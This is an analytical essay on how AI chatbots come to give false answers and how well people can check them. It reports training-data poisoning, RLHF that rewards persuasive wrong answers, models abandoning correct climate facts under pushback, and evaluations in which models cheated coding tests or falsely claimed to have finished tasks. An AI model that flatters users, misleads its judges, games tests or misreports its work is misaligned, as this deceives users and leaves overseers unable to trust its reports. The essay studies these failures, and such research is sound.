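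Amin also reports that the cooperation continues in 34 leading models, but that result comes from comparing a coding test with GPQA, and neither measures whether a model repeats misconceptions. In the abstract, Amin also claims that a small adjustment inside one model "corrects 60% of misaligned outputs". According to the results section, the adjustment changed the output on 60% of prompts, which doesn't show that the new outputs were true.

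The study gives some reason to think that the 2021 pattern doesn't hold for larger models in general, and Full Fact's chatbots also resisted entrenched falsehoods. The study doesn't establish how much of the improvement comes from better data. TruthfulQA can't measure the error about the asylum rate, because its questions are about long-held misconceptions.

### Small amounts of deliberate contamination

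People can also plant falsehoods in training text. In a study from January 2025, Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the change. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relations. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and roughly four in five of its warnings were correct.

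*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 study which found that as few as 250 documents can compromise models of several sizes, trained on datasets of several sizes. Collecting more training text would make attacks harder if an attacker had to supply a fixed share of it, but not if a small fixed number of documents is enough. 250 documents are 0.025% of a million but only 0.000025% of a billion.

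However, "compromise" can mean any planted fault, so 250 documents may not be enough to make a model assert a chosen falsehood. Both studies measure what a deliberate attack can do, but neither shows how often attacks succeed in practice. They are evidence against the idea that enough good text will always cancel the effect of a little bad text.

### Searching the web before answering

Morris proposes that chatbots avoid outdated answers by checking live, authoritative sources and naming them. But a live search also exposes the chatbots to whatever else is on the web that day.

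People often take NewsGuard's August 2025 audit as evidence that searching made chatbots worse. The ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of cases, up from 18% a year before. Over the same year, they gained live web search and went from declining to answer 31% of questions to declining none.

By subtraction, the chatbots answered without repeating the false claim in about 51% of cases in 2024 and 65% in 2025. So of every 31 refusals, about 14 turned into good answers and 17 into false ones. With one point for a good answer and one point off for a false one, as in AA-Omniscience, the score per 100 questions would have fallen only from 33 to 30. But accepting an answer became riskier for the reader, because the share of answers that were false rose from about 26% in 2024 (18 of 69) to 35% in 2025.

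The audit can't show how much of this was due to searching, because the chatbots and the false claims had also changed. Perplexity, which was already a search tool, went from debunking every claim to repeating almost half of them, so the addition of search can't be the whole explanation. Bad sources are also hard to exclude. After March 2025, Microsoft's Copilot no longer quoted the Pravda network directly, but it drew instead on the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site.

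Results from August 2026 are more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

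NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines by counting how often each failed to challenge a false narrative at all. Chatbots did better than lists of search results, but the AI summaries that now appear above those lists did worse. All these products draw on the web, so answer quality evidently depends on how each product selects and uses what it finds. The questions were new, so the results only suggest an improvement since 2025.

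### False claims that nobody has yet corrected

Many of the narratives in NPR's test had been circulating for weeks or months, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked them. A claim that is only a few hours old is harder to handle, because a search may find almost nothing but pages repeating it until someone writes a correction.

In a trial published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its fact checks of them. Several chatbots gave misinformation at both stages, so a published correction doesn't guarantee a right answer. Until a correction exists, a chatbot's best answer may be that it has found no reliable confirmation.

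Chatbots' accuracy on breaking news therefore depends partly on people who investigate claims and publish what they find. If readers came to rely on chatbots instead, and fewer of those people could afford to continue their work, the chatbots would have less to retrieve.

### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Retrieval should make answers easier to check, because readers can open the sources, but a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, suggests that citations alone shouldn't reassure them. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 35% of those about foreign policy cited state-controlled media. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking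 citations were the most likely to contain errors.

The worried argument was based on the assumption that right and wrong answers have much the same style. If Forum AI's finding is correct, the problem is worse, because a polished answer would be a reason for more suspicion. Length may explain part of the finding, since an answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong somewhere. If each claim is 98% likely to be right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims contains an error 10% of the time and an answer with 20 claims 33% of the time. Forum AI also used its own AI model to grade the answers, so the percentages are only as reliable as that model. Anthropic responded by asking to review the data.

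### The same model with ten fringe physics papers

Collins and colleagues came close to a good test of retrieval, which would keep the model the same and change only what it can look up. They made two custom versions of ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, leaving its parameters unchanged, and gave each version ten papers from viXra, a repository for physics outside the mainstream. One set of papers was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory.

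Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether the constant can be derived from optimal packing, the mathematics of fitting objects together tightly. Plain GPT-5.1 answered that there was no theoretical basis for this, and got 7 and 8. The version with the fringe papers answered that it could be, and got 0 from both. The plain model got 7 and 9 for its answer on whether gravitational waves exist. The altered version answered that they do but are not ripples in spacetime, and got 1 and 0. The plain model's marks were generally between 6 and 10, and the altered versions' between 0 and 2.

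GPT-5.1 had evidently stored the mainstream answers, so the altered versions weren't wrong for lack of knowledge. But Collins and colleagues both supplied the papers and instructed the model to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. An ordinary web search comes with no such instruction, so the drop in marks doesn't measure the effect of finding ten bad pages. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and set the questions, although bias alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

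The plain models also had weaknesses. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two models' answers included the fact that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None included the fact that LIGO couldn't have identified a black hole of 1,000 solar masses.

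Collins and colleagues argue that models usually give mainstream answers in technical fields because mainstream work dominates what is online. They don't think a model has an equivalent to the way a scientist learns from colleagues which papers to ignore. They spent about ten hours choosing the papers for each altered version and a few more writing the instructions, and a new user would see no sign of either. They expected the fluent, detailed answers to convince non-specialists but did not test this.

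## Training on human approval when the judge cannot tell right from wrong

The physicists who marked the altered versions of ChatGPT gave false answers close to zero because they knew the subject. Markers without a physics degree might have been more generous, and in feedback training the marks determine what a model learns. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
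2. People score the answers, or say which of two they prefer.
3. Because people are slow and expensive, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts.
4. The reward model scores a great many new answers, and a procedure adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

None of these steps compares an answer with the world.

Suppose a model answers a hard question in one of two ways. The right answer is plain and admits that the evidence is mixed. The wrong one is fluent and cites a precise, invented figure. Judges approve the plain right answer 60% of the time and the persuasive wrong one 70% of the time. At first, 80 of the model's 100 drafts are right and 20 are wrong, so the judges approve 48 right drafts and 14 wrong ones. If developers now train the model to imitate the 62 approved drafts, it will give the wrong answer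 14/62, or 23%, of the time. After nine such rounds it is wrong half the time, and after 20 rounds about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, approval has risen from 62% to 68%, so a developer who looks only at approval sees steady improvement. (Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which would stop the drift earlier.)

The same judges might reject nearly every badly written wrong answer, and so look quite competent when tested on the untrained model. They do no harm if the model can write a persuasive right answer that they approve 80% of the time, because training will then favour that answer. The danger is greatest where the model doesn't have the right answer, or where people don't want to hear it.

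### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used small models with 7 billion parameters and two tasks for which they had the right answers.

In the reading task, the model received a passage of several thousand words and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The 35 judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to judge the model's answer, too little time to read it all. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

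For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts about arguments of this kind, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Judges in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A program solved the problem only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

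| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Catch rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the fall. In the first setting, judges did worse than chance after training. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds compared with 540).

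Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One judge agreed with an argument about open-access journals because of its made-up economic statistics. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

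Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen defends the set-up as realistic, which the commenter doubts. Another commenter says that Claude Fable 5 found truncated inputs in the code, but the commenter hadn't checked this. If so, the model being trained may often have lacked the part of the passage it needed, and could then raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

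The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary feedback training makes models misleading. They are better evidence about the judges, because real people accepted more of the wrong answers that the training produced, even if the training code had bugs. Judges with more time might well have caught more of these errors.

### Right answers that models give up

A model can also have the right answer and then abandon it. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. The UCL researchers tested 33 models, though not every model in every experiment. The models answered simple questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*.

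The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 of the models. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Every model gave way on some answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Under sustained pressure, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, 2026).

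News accounts differ on how easily the models gave way. Global Issues reports that eight in ten of the answers *that changed* did so at the first sign of disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that the models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. That can't mean eight in ten of all right answers, because accuracy would then have fallen by about 72 points. By a rough calculation, the models gave up a little over a third of their right answers in total, and nearly 30% at the first mild objection. That is still a lot, because an objection like "I don't think that's right" contains almost no evidence that the answer is wrong.

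As with the clerk's question about Mill Bridge, more data would not have prevented these errors, because the models had just answered the same questions correctly.

But the test includes challenges only to correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake. Fabricated evidence is also a harder case than bare disagreement, because a model that can't look up a supposed new study has some reason to take it into account, though not enough to abandon well-established physics.

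*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that just asking "Are you sure?" changed the answer in 4% to 11% of cases. This matters because objecting is one of the few checks available to someone who doesn't know the subject, and it works only if the model drops wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and the model drops 30% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones when the user objects. If she keeps only the remaining answers, she has 63 right and 4 wrong. Her error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but she loses 27 right answers. If the model drops 30% of both right and wrong answers, she loses 30 answers and her error rate is still 10%.

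Feedback training is an obvious explanation for this behaviour, since it can reward agreement just as it can reward persuasive wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The explanation is plausible, but testing finished models can't establish it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the explanation fits its data but that the researchers could not look inside the models.

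Some sycophancy is also easy to reduce. In *SWAY* (2026), Claude Sonnet showed almost no tendency to side with an opinion implied by the question when it was made to reason step by step before answering. It still agreed more when given supporting evidence and less when given opposing evidence, so it had not just become unwilling to change its answer. But this result covers one model and one mild form of pressure, without a user who kept objecting.

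In the climate study, average accuracy was 88.6% in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese. In Swahili it was only 78.3%, in Urdu 81.4%, and in both Hindi and Bengali 83.6%. The models therefore made nearly twice as many errors in Swahili as in English (21.7% compared with 11.4%). According to Hindustan Times, the study attributes the differences to the quality and quantity of the training data in each language. If so, they support the optimistic claim that more data fills gaps. Swahili speakers may also have fewer sources in their own language for checking answers, which would make errors harder to catch.

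### Do the errors that remain escape reviewers?

Expert judges have weaknesses too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers plans to have AI agents take over research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The researchers worry that the agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a new system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

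The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. Training on human feedback teaches an agent to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, but not the ones they overlook, which it may even reward. So the remaining mistakes will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and another round of review by similar people won't help much.

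The mistakes that remain after training are, almost by definition, harder to catch, but whether this does any harm depends on how many get past reviewers. Suppose 20 of 100 research reports contain a mistake. In 15 the mistake is obvious, and reviewers catch 80% of these. In the other five it is subtle, and they catch 20%. Now suppose training removes 80% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, leaving three obvious and four subtle. The catch rate falls from 65% to 46%, as expected, but reviewers also miss fewer mistakes, 3.8 per 100 reports instead of 7.

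Reviewers let more mistakes through only if training also creates new subtle ones. In this example, four sound reports becoming subtly wrong would bring the missed mistakes back to 7. Wen and colleagues reported something close to this drift, in which persuasive wrong answers replace plain right ones. In their first setting, correctness barely changed, while the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. However, this is the study whose code is in dispute, which weakens its support for the argument.

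Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Models therefore often produce work that only looks finished, but these figures aren't evidence that reviewers miss it, because each case had to be caught to be counted. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are currently easy to catch. The remaining errors can also become harder to find for reasons other than training on approval. In experiments by Hron and colleagues, error detectors did worse on larger models that had no feedback training, although part of that decline came from errors being rarer.

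Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but the paper argues that training optimises an agent for approval more strongly than a career does a person. It also argues that an agent will make some mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer wouldn't think to look for that.

In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment research, experiments might expose such mistakes only after developers had released a dangerous system. In everyday life, someone given the wrong tax deadline finds out when the penalty notice arrives, but someone who wrongly believes that carbon dioxide has little effect on the climate may never find out.

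### Tasks that a program can check

Developers can avoid relying on human approval when a program can check the result. The program can compare the model's final answer to a math problem with a known answer, or run the model's code on test cases. The reward depends only on the outcome, so a confident tone doesn't increase it. For formal proofs, a proof assistant can check every step.

In a small comparison by Wen and colleagues, models rewarded for actual correctness were right more often than models rewarded by a substitute for human judgement, and their wrong answers misled people much less. This supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem, though the same reservation about the code applies.

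Their programming task also shows that automating the scoring isn't enough. A program did the scoring under both rewards, but the misleading reward required a model's code to pass only the two easiest tests, while the better one required it to pass all of them. A model can learn to satisfy an automatic check that covers too little, just as it can learn to satisfy a hurried person. Comparing final answers has a similar weakness, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward.

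Nor does an automatic check teach a model to admit ignorance, unless developers also take off points for wrong answers, as AA-Omniscience does.

### How far the gains carry over

Most questions people ask a chatbot come with no such check. The hope is that a model trained on enough mathematics and code will learn general habits, such as testing each step and noticing contradictions, and apply them to history or medicine. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for tasks that people judge badly. Models write well even though no program can score an essay the way it scores a sum. Ordinary feedback training could explain this without any transfer from mathematics, because people are fairly good at judging writing.

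The climate study gives a rough idea of how far transfer had got by 2026, when developers had been training leading models on mathematics and code for some time. The researchers asked the models 656 questions about climate policies and checked the answers against En-ROADS, a climate simulator developed by Climate Interactive and MIT Sloan. The models did fairly well on the effects of single policies. When asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, they were right 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, compared with 88% to 96% for the best models on textbook questions.

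This is evidence against easy transfer, because working out how two policies interact takes the kind of step-by-step reasoning that mathematics is supposed to teach. It isn't decisive, since a few models can do well even when the average is poor, and a model may reason soundly from assumptions that differ from the simulator's.

The policy questions also show that an uncheckable question can become checkable. Few people could say from their own knowledge whether a carbon tax makes a subsidy for solar power more or less effective, so their approval would be a poor guide. But the En-ROADS simulator calculates an answer, so developers could use it to train a model without asking for anyone's approval. The model would then learn whatever the simulator calculates, including any errors. Better models can also make more tasks checkable. If every attempt at a task is hopeless, a grader has nothing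 to reward, but once some attempts are partly right, the grader can use a list of requirements to tell which are better.

Nobody can measure the transfer where no check exists, because doing so would require the missing answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experimenting with questions whose answers experts can judge easily and laypeople can't. Researchers could give laypeople various kinds of help and use the experts' verdicts to see which kinds bring the laypeople closer to the truth. They could learn a good deal about ordinary users this way, but less about questions that experts can't judge either.

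## Non-experts checking AI answers: an experiment with 106 people

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to check a language model's answers to 48 questions each, a test of laypeople much like the one Bowkis and colleagues suggested. The freelancers could use the web and spent about 20 minutes on each question, or about 16 hours per person. They did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer unread.

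### The questions, the answers and the guidance

The participants lived in the UK and had already completed a short trial version of the task. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or the invented language Lojban. Experts had written or reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. Participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two sentences that differed by one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The AI went through the sentence piece by piece and chose *klaku*, saying that *krixa* means "scream".

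For each question, participants first used a slider to show how probable they thought each option was. They then read the AI's answer, moved the slider again, researched the question without using any other AI, and gave a final probability. The answers came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

Half of them also received guidance written by the same GPT-4 model. It listed six questions worth researching, each marked as high, medium or low priority. For the funeral sentence, the two high-priority questions were about the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, and a low-priority one was about idiomatic nuances.

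### No better than accepting every answer

Participants chose the right option 73% of the time with guidance and 74% without, compared with 75% for the AI. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Guidance is unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point, judging by the published spread of the scores.

Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, participants with guidance averaged 72%, significantly worse than the 74% for those without. In the second, participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and could take longer than 20 minutes, although few did. The disadvantage disappeared, but neither group averaged more than 75%.

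Participants may have caught some errors despite these scores. Someone who accepted all 48 answers would have got 36 right. With two options per question, rejecting a wrong answer would add a point to that score, and rejecting a right one would subtract a point. The averages of 74% and 73% correspond to about 35.5 and 35 right answers, so on average participants rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

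An earlier experiment by the same team gives a better idea of the catch rate. In it, 192 people each chatted freely with GPT-3.5 about four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly beforehand. They chose the right option 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model on its own (75%). They were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. By a rough calculation, they also rejected about 18% of the model's 576 right answers, so they lost about 100 right answers and gained 72.

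Even so, only about 20% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 25% of the model's answers overall. Roughly 40% of the answers they rejected were wrong. Checking like this would be useful if rejected answers went to an expert, but it does harm if the checker switches to the other option. The catch rate also somewhat overstates how well participants spotted errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot itself had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In most of the others, participants had got it to contradict itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies.

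Another ten people answered the main experiment's 48 questions by searching the web, without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the participants who did see them, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two got only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a reliable average, but the spread suggests that the AI's answers may have held back the best participants as well as helping the worst. Recchia and colleagues tried to teach the two top scorers' methods to a newer model, GPT-4o, by training it on records of their research. The model then simulated research of its own, but this didn't help it answer more questions correctly.

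### How research increased confidence in wrong answers

On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but it should have lowered their confidence in wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Participants' explanations of their decisions show signs of both.

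Three participants favoured answers that were wrong. One had looked into every guidance question about a medical condition and found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This participant concluded that the AI must be right and could have put the probability at 100%. Another, on a question about hearsay, found several exceptions that seemed to make the evidence admissible and saw no argument for the other option. The third didn't fully understand a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

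The AI's track record is a good reason to accept an answer, as the third participant did, but it isn't a reason to be more confident after the research than before.

Finding no contradiction justifies some extra confidence. Suppose a person is 75% confident in an answer, and that her research would expose a wrong answer 40% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing wrong, her confidence should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 83%. If she exposes a wrong answer, her confidence in it should drop to zero. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, this average rose, which means that people gave too much weight to the support they found or missed evidence against the answer.

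Bias is one possible cause, but a person may also misread a rule about hearsay because she lacks legal training, whatever she thinks of the AI. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed another group to investigate the same answers without believing that they came from a source that was usually right.

Participants who had guidance moved as far towards wrong answers as those who didn't, but less far towards right ones. The guidance seems to have made people more hesitant but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

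Part of the reason is that much of the guidance was poor. For each of the 12 questions that the AI got wrong, an expert judged which of the six guidance questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. At least one always was, but on average only 39% were, and only 55% of those marked as high priority. One participant decided to reject the AI's answer if research on any guidance question contradicted it. That plan is sensible if the guidance covers the point where the AI went wrong, but most of these questions did not. A model that misses an exception to a rule when answering may well miss it again when writing the guidance.

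An obvious remedy is to do the research before looking at the AI's answer. Suppose a person working alone is right 73% of the time, like the ten who had no AI answers, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She and the AI would then agree on about 62% of two-choice questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. When they disagreed, neither would be much more reliable than a coin toss, so she would know to take those questions to an expert. Reading the AI's answer first makes agreement much less informative, because the answer influences what she looks for and how she interprets what she finds. In practice, the gain would be smaller than in this example, since a misleading web page or an awkwardly worded question can mislead both a person and an AI.

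Designers have tried milder versions of this. According to *VArify* (2026), some systems delay the AI's answer or ask the user for an initial judgement first. An initial judgement alone may not be enough, though. The 106 participants gave one for every question before doing any research, and on average it was little better than a guess.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An influential 2022 experiment had given more hopeful results. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in many subjects, and others from QuALITY, which asks about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Bowman and colleagues thought participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

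Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted the messages participants had sent. On MMLU, participants who reached the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, and those who reached a wrong one had sent 5.6. Participants were most accurate when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If participants had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have tended to go with better answers.

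The reanalysis suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Let *k* be the share of questions that a person knows and *a* the model's accuracy, and suppose that the two are independent. The person gets all of *k* right, and the model gets a share *a* of the remaining questions right. Together they score

$$k + (1-k)a$$

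Subtracting *a*, the model's score on its own, leaves a gain of *k*(1 − *a*), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong.

If the person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the team scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. That is 8 points better than the model and 48 points better than the person. If the model is right 95% of the time and the questions are harder, so that the person knows only 5% of the answers, the team scores 95.25%, a quarter of a point better than the model.

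The catch rate under this strategy is *k*, because the person catches a wrong answer only if she already knows the right one. So a team can beat both of its members even though the person can't check answers to questions she couldn't have answered herself.

Even these small gains depend on her always being right when she thinks she knows. In the second example, if she is right on only 80% of the questions she answers herself, the team scores 94.25%, which is worse than the model alone. Overruling the model helps only if she is more accurate than the model on the questions where she does it, which becomes harder as models improve. The gain also shrinks if the questions she knows are mostly easy ones that the model also gets right.

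The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. People probably send more messages when a question is hard, so longer conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if asking more questions helped. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation doesn't work for QuALITY. Participants hadn't read the stories, so they couldn't have known the answers in advance, but people with a model still did better than either alone, and the number of messages made no significant difference. Those participants must have contributed something other than prior knowledge, perhaps by finding the relevant passages.

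In a wider review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and their findings agree with the formula. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, they tended to do worse than the AI alone.

### An old model, simple help and two-choice questions

GPT-4 was more than two years old when the paper appeared, and a current model would probably get more of the 48 questions right. That wouldn't make checking any easier, because the rarer errors are, the fewer right answers a participant can reject before checking does more harm than good. But current models can also link to the sources for their claims. Participants didn't have these links, and a good one might have saved them much of the searching.

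The help was also simple. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as a multi-round debate between two AI systems, or about expert checkers.

Two-choice questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. They make errors easy to correct, because anyone who rejects the wrong option is left with the right one. But they make checking harder in other ways, because a choice between A and B has to be judged as a whole. A long answer contains many claims, and a reader who finds a false one has a reason to doubt the rest.

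The experiment therefore shows that time, money, web access and a list of things to look up aren't always enough for non-experts to check AI answers, even when they know that one answer in several is wrong. It doesn't show that non-experts can't check them. It also sets a standard for tests of other checking methods, which should do better than accepting every answer. Many methods that look helpful may not.

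### Do explanations help or just persuade?

All 106 participants saw the AI's reasoning along with its answer, so the experiment can't show how much of their trust came from the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) varied the explanation and kept the rest the same. The researchers gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They chose the problems so that half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct without looking anything up, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

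One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
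| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Defence of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this only weakly. Full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers but barely changed the share of wrong answers they accepted, and a defence of the answer raised that share by about four percentage points. The residual error in the last column, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest for the group that saw no explanation.

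The group that saw arguments for and against did best on both measures of error. But each group had only 25 people, so each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, and differences between two groups of less than roughly 14 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. All the differences in wrong answers accepted are smaller than that. An experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people makes the result more believable. People who first read arguments for both options did better than the others on questions that the AI got wrong, although not significantly better overall.

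The study also gives people reason to distrust their own sense of having understood. In 83% of cases, participants found the one-sided defence helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other kind of explanation. Yet a different model had written that defence after DeepSeek R1 had answered. Participants found the full reasoning, which DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering, helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct.

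Other experiments found clearer harm from explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large 2025 experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. Some had only the document, some also had an AI-written explanation, and some had passages that a search program picked from it. Explanations and passages both saved time, but explanations made people worse at spotting wrong answers. The researchers considered the passages a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

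The difference is probably because a passage gives the reader something to compare with the answer, whereas an explanation by the AI mostly gives her more of the AI's own claims. This fits the finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify. It also means that a display can look like evidence without helping the reader check the answer. *VArify* cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, put too much trust in wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

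### Length and references as signs of quality

Readers who can't judge the content of an answer can still see how long it is, how well it reads and how many sources it lists. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three people evaluate four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts. The evaluators tended to take length and many references as signs of quality, and often didn't check whether the references were relevant. One criticised a complete answer for being too short.

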